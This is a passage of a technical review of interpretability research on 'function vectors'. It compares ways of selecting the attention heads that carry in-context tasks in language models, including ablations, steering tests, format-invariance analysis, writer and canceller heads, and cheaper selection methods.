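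The agreement is encouraging, but the test was lenient because Nam and colleagues fitted ten masks per task and used each head's highest facilitation score from any of them. In their separate experiments on syntax, common sense and mathematics, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one run, but far fewer kept the same role in every run. A model apparently has several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. If so, no single list of important heads, whether from AIE or from a mask, can be complete.

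A facilitating head may also play no part in inferring the task. To answer an antonym prompt, the model must infer that it should give opposites and then find the opposite of a word such as "tall", and a head can count as facilitating if it helps with either step. To separate these steps, Nam and colleagues trained masks that stopped the model from doing a task when the prompt gave ten examples, but not when it gave a written instruction and one example. They trained each mask on five tasks and tested it on the sixth.

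Accuracy with ten examples fell to zero on the sixth task. With instructions, it held up well for capitals, French translation and past tenses, but fell from 98% to 21% for plurals. The heads that infer a task from examples thus seem largely shared between tasks, which supports Todd and colleagues' decision to use one set of heads for all tasks. However, Nam and colleagues did not compare these more specific masks with AIE, which would have been a closer test.

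### Function vectors in 36 models

Most of the ablation evidence comes from older models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors much more widely, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Function vectors were one of three methods they tested for steering a model by changing its internal activity, on tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation.

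The first tests used settings close to the original ones, with up to 16 heads in models of 14 billion parameters or fewer and up to 64 in larger models. Later tests covered every layer, 2 to 1,024 heads, and multipliers on the vector from 0.5 to 64. The table gives the share of model-and-task combinations in which adding a vector to a prompt with no examples produced more than a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples. The last row is for the whole-state method of Hendel and colleagues, which does not select heads.

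| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Whole-state task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

About a quarter of combinations failed to reach half of five-example accuracy, even when counted generously by using the best settings for each. Translation out of English was especially difficult. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in architectural features such as model size, number of heads and type of attention, but found no clear pattern.

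These failures could come from choosing the wrong heads or from adding the vector badly. Head selection clearly doesn't explain all of them, since the whole-state method often failed too. The best layer and strength also differed between models, so a vector made from the right heads could fail at the default settings. The search improved results a great deal, but it varied the number of heads as well as the layer and strength, so the improvement can't be attributed to layer and strength alone.

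The number of heads needed is stronger evidence against selection. On the country-capitals task, GPT-J came close to its best result with only two heads, but Mistral-v0.3 7B showed no benefit until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it continued to improve up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues took this as evidence that the information is not always concentrated in a few heads. It could equally mean that a few heads do carry the information but AIE ranks them too low. They tried no other ranking, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

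In their maps of individual heads, the high-scoring heads were again much the same across tasks in GPT-J but varied in Llama-3.1 8B, so averaging over tasks could rank some important heads too low. The ablation results don't settle whether this happens, because Yin and Steinhardt tested neither Llama 3.1 nor Mistral. Their finding that models need FV heads may not extend to the newer models in which function vectors fail.

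### Heads for relations in images

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues applied the score to two models that take both images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2026, first released in October 2025). Each prompt had four example images and a query image. If the relation was "above", each example named one object and then the object above it, and the model had to do the same for the query. In the scrambled prompts, each of the four example answers fitted a different relation, so the examples favoured none of them.

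Fu and colleagues ranked heads separately for each relation instead of averaging over tasks. Accuracy rose quickly as they added heads to the vector, peaked at 6 to 12, and then fell, which they attributed to less informative heads adding noise. GPT-J's accuracy had levelled off instead, and Mistral's had kept rising, so the best number evidently has to be found for each model and kind of task, and a fixed share such as 2% can include too many heads or too few.

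The models were poor at the task to begin with. On synthetic images, four examples raised OpenFlamingo's accuracy only from 4.8% to 9.7%, and Qwen3-VL's from 19.5% to 26.8%. Because the models performed so poorly, their clean averages may represent the relation only weakly.

Fu and colleagues also trained the vectors directly, starting from the sum of the selected heads' outputs and leaving the model unchanged. On images of objects absent from the training set, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples, 23.3% with the original vector and 72.2% with the trained one. A single vector added at one layer could therefore raise the score far more than the selected heads' averages had, so the main limit in this case was the vector's content rather than how it was added.

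## Input format, opposing heads and a cheaper selection method, 2026

Todd and colleagues varied the format of only the prompts that received a function vector. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson, University of Amsterdam, released February 2026) also varied the format of the prompts used to extract the vector.

### One concept in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, where the answer is a letter. They ran 50 prompts for each concept in each format, 1,050 in total, through two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5. They averaged the AIE over all the formats and summed the outputs of the top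 heads.

They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice antonym vector was much closer to the multiple-choice vectors for other concepts than to the open-ended antonym vector. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself instead of an answer letter, so the letters did not cause the grouping.

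Differences in which heads were selected don't explain this either. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads were in the top ten for every format, and their outputs were also nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Among multiple-choice prompts alone, their outputs grouped by concept. The same head can apparently encode a task differently in different formats.

Input format seems to affect the choice of heads less than it affects the vectors. An earlier study by the same group, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), scored heads on antonyms in three formats instead of one, and 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, six heads reached the top ten only for multiple choice.

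### Heads that carry a concept across formats

To look for heads that represent a concept in the same way whatever the format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience. For each head they took four steps:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts.
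3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept, whatever their formats, and 0 otherwise.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

The table shows four pairs of prompts and two imaginary heads. Head A would get a high score because its outputs are similar when the concept is the same. Head B would get a low one because its outputs follow the format.

| Pair of prompts | Mark | Similarity, head A | Similarity, head B |
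|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended antonym, multiple-choice antonym | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Open-ended plural, multiple-choice plural | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Open-ended antonym, open-ended plural | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Multiple-choice antonym, multiple-choice plural | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The RSA score uses neither patching nor correct answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model uses the head's output. Opiełka and colleagues called the summed outputs of the top RSA heads a concept vector. The next table gives the number of heads that the RSA and AIE rankings share. The last column gives the number of shared heads expected in the top 100 if the rankings were unrelated.

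| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The two lists share almost no heads at the top, which is the only part a function vector uses, although both kinds of head are at similar depths. Further down, the lists share at least about three times as many heads as expected by chance, so the two properties are related.

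### Steering the answer to "salty"

To compare what the two kinds of vector do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed three examples of one concept with two of English-to-French translation. The models tended to translate the query, so the researchers added a vector to steer them to the other concept. In an antonym prompt with the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without a vector gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added antonym vectors from each format.

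| Vector | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the French function vector made the model give the antonym in French, and the multiple-choice vector made it start an answer with a bracket, as in the prompts that supplied the vector. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised French answers almost as much as those from French prompts, which suggests that they carry a general signal for a foreign language.

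The "salty" results are typical of a wider trade-off. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost much of that effect when the formats differed, especially with multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with format. They did almost nothing in zero-shot prompts, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

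These tests used quite different settings from those of 2023. Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength of the vector by testing on antonyms, and settled on one to five heads and a multiplier of 10 or 15. Todd and colleagues had used 100 heads in Llama 2 70B and no multiplier. Multiplying a function vector by 10 or 15 could exaggerate whatever it carries about format, and because the settings were chosen on antonyms, the antonym results may make both kinds of vector look better than they are.

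### Patching between formats

One objection to the comparison of heads is that selecting heads by AIE might favour those whose output is tied to the prompt format and miss the others. The clean and shuffled prompts usually have the same format, so a format-bound head can still restore the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether AIE misses the concept-vector heads because patching is done within a single format. In Llama 3.1 70B, they recorded outputs in one format and patched them into shuffled prompts in another, for all six combinations. Between one and four of the five best heads were among the usual top five by AIE, and none were among the top five by RSA, so single-format patching does not explain why AIE misses the concept-vector heads.

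The result is clearest for open-ended prompts. The best head had an effect of 0.41 when outputs from French prompts were inserted into English ones, and 0.23 when the outputs came from multiple-choice prompts. Outputs from one format can evidently work in another despite near-orthogonality. When the shuffled prompts were multiple choice, the largest effect was only 0.01 or 0.02, so the ranking of heads is less reliable there. If effects within that format are also small, an AIE averaged over formats mostly reflects the open-ended prompts.

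The role of the concept-vector heads in ordinary use remains unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggested that these heads might detect the concept while the FV heads carry out the task, or that they might be a backup. In either case, patching one head at a time could miss a useful head, as it can with AND gates and backup heads. Ablating the whole group would be more informative, but the study did not do this.

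### Writers and cancellers

A head can also respond to the examples and push the model away from the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) sorted heads into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Although the title calls them function-vector heads, Wang did not choose them by AIE.

The models were Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. Each prompt had four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. In one family of tasks, the label depended on a numerical comparison, for example A when the digits added up to more than 7. In the other, it depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

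Wang measured how far each head's output pointed towards the right label in the model's final scoring step, and selected the 20 to 30 heads per setting where this depended on the example labels. Wang then took pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and intervened on each candidate's direct route to the output. Heads counted as writers if this moved the prediction towards the right label by at least 5% of the difference between the two prompts, and as cancellers if it moved the prediction away by at least as much. Across the six combinations of task and model, 54 heads qualified as writers and 27 as cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both tasks.

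The table gives accuracy on 500 new prompts after setting each group's output to zero.

| Rule and model | All heads | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
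| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Removing cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the first setting, the writers and cancellers almost exactly offset each other. Wang measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing the writers lowered this difference by 0.25 on average, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged, so ablating the whole set at once would have hidden the effect of each group.

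The models did poorly on these tasks, given that random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The accuracy results also depend on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, removing cancellers changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, and removing writers improved it on the divisibility rules. The average change in log-probability had the same direction under both types of ablation, so it is stronger evidence for two opposing groups.

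### How a signed ranking treats cancellers

Todd and colleagues chose the heads with the most positive average indirect effect (AIE). A head whose average output pushes against the right answer should get a negative score and so stay out of the function vector. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the top heads by AIE hurt accuracy, which is consistent with those heads pushing toward the right answer.

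In tasks like Wang's, a head that opposes the right label might instead score close to zero, and the ranking would still leave it out. The right label is A on some prompts and B on others, so the head pushes in different directions on different prompts, and much of its effect would average out.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a head's effect, because the same head can change roles between tasks. In Pythia 410M, removing the heads that acted as cancellers on the comparison rules lowered the score (logit) of the correct antonym by 1.56, so as a group they supported antonyms. They still suppressed the correct answer on capitals of countries. A head with a CIE of 0.04 on one task and −0.04 on another has an AIE of zero over the two, the same as a head that does nothing.

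Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, would also select cancellers. Wang ranked heads this way, measuring how much replacing their output with an average changed the prediction. On the comparison rules, the top 20 heads included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Wang left a direct comparison with AIE to future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the usual FV heads are writers.

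### Choosing heads by their distance from a corpus average

Adler and colleagues chose heads without patching or shuffled prompts. They expected a head involved in a task to output something unusual when the prompt demonstrates that task. Their prompts had the form "hot: cold" and ended in a colon after the query, so they needed to know what each head normally outputs at a colon.

They estimated this from ordinary web text. For each head they measured how much attention a colon gives, on average, to each common type of token, and combined this with what the head would pass on from the average state of that token. They called the estimate a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average. The head's deviation on a task is

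r(ℓ,j) = ā(ℓ,j,t) − m(ℓ,j)

where ā(ℓ,j,t) is the head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts and m(ℓ,j) is the mean-field estimate for a colon. They ranked heads by the length of r(ℓ,j) and took the top ten for each task. They could then build the function vector either from the ordinary averages, as in 2023, or from the deviations.

The deviation takes much less compute to calculate than AIE. AIE takes 2,080 patched runs per task with Gemma-2-2B's 208 heads and the ten shuffled prompts used here. The deviation takes one ordinary run per task prompt, plus a pass over the corpus that only has to be done once for all tasks.

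Adler and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, ranking heads by AIE separately for each task. The table shows zero-shot accuracy when they added one summed vector at a single layer. I added the averages in the last row.

| Task | AIE heads, ordinary averages | AIE heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, ordinary averages | Mean-field heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
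| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |
| Average | 38% | 58% | 42% | 39% |

The complete 2023 method and the complete mean-field method score almost the same, at 38% and 39%, but they fail on different tasks. Combining AIE's heads with the deviations gave the best average. At least for those heads, subtracting what a head writes at any colon seems to remove interfering material.

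The two methods shared two or three of their ten heads. The heads chosen by AIE were mostly in layers 12 to 15, and head 0 of layer 14 ranked first on every task. The mean-field heads were in layers 6 to 9 and varied more between tasks. In GPT-J, the mean-field method found four to seven of the ten heads from 2023, and accuracy was about the same with either set on the three tasks tested. Random sets of ten heads reached at most 1% accuracy. The choice of heads therefore matters greatly, but AIE's choice is not the only good one.

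AIE's limited room to rise on guessable tasks doesn't explain which method won. On shuffled prompts, the right answer had an average probability of 35% for antonyms, 28% for currencies and 4% for French translation. Yet the heads AIE selected did far better than the other method's heads on currencies and worse on translation.

A likelier weakness of the mean-field ranking is that it measures how far a head departs from its usual output, but not in which direction. A canceller that departs far would rank as high as a writer, and so would a head that responds to the prompt's layout. Heads like these may cause the ranking's failures on capitals and currencies, though Adler and colleagues did not test that.

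### Adding each head at its own layer

Adler and colleagues also added each head's vector at that head's own layer instead of adding the sum of the vectors at one layer. Average accuracy over all tasks, selections and vector types was 0.570 with separate addition and 0.442 with the sum. Both selections gained about equally, so the method of addition did not bias the comparison between them.

Todd and colleagues had found little difference in GPT-J, so the accuracy lost by summing evidently varies by model. With the same AIE-selected heads and ordinary averages, separate addition raised accuracy from 7% to 53% on currencies and from 47% to 80% on past tenses. Some of the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found across 36 models could have the same cause, since they too added a single sum.

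### Significance tests, log probabilities and single prompts

Two other studies replaced the fixed number of heads with a statistical test. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether each head's effect was larger than chance would explain. A head with no real effect is as likely to have a negative score on a prompt as a positive one, so they randomly flipped the signs of the scores 5,000 times and recorded the highest score of any head each time. They kept a head if its real score exceeded 95% of those maxima, which limits the chance of admitting even one head with no real effect to about 5%.

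Xu and colleagues also measured the CIE as a difference in log probabilities. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. This addresses part of the problem Zhang and Nanda raised about raw probability, but very small probabilities can then have a large influence. The heads that passed also depended on what they scrambled. In Llama 3.1 70B, scrambling the examples selected heads in layers 17 to 40, while scrambling the query selected later ones.

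Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, built function vectors from the heads that passed a test of this kind, with logit difference as the outcome. The task was to continue patterns of arbitrary words, such as repeating the first word after the second. In Gemma-2-2B, 29 heads passed, which is 14% of the total compared with the usual 2%. Their vector raised zero-shot accuracy on that pattern from 1% to 86% when Wessel multiplied it by 25, but only to 2% at its natural strength. One of the strongest heads was head 0 of layer 14, which had also ranked first on all six of Adler and colleagues' tasks.

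Selecting heads by a significance test rather than a ranking makes the number of heads depend partly on the size of the experiment, because a very small effect can pass the test with enough prompts. Wessel did not compare the 29 heads with a smaller set, so it is unclear whether the extra heads helped.

The other change is to the vector, while the heads are still chosen by causal mediation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took function vectors from single prompts instead of averaging over many. They also restricted the last token to attending to one example and the query, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these closely matched the vector from the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2-2B. When some examples fitted more than one rule, the FV heads attended more to the examples that fitted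 only one.
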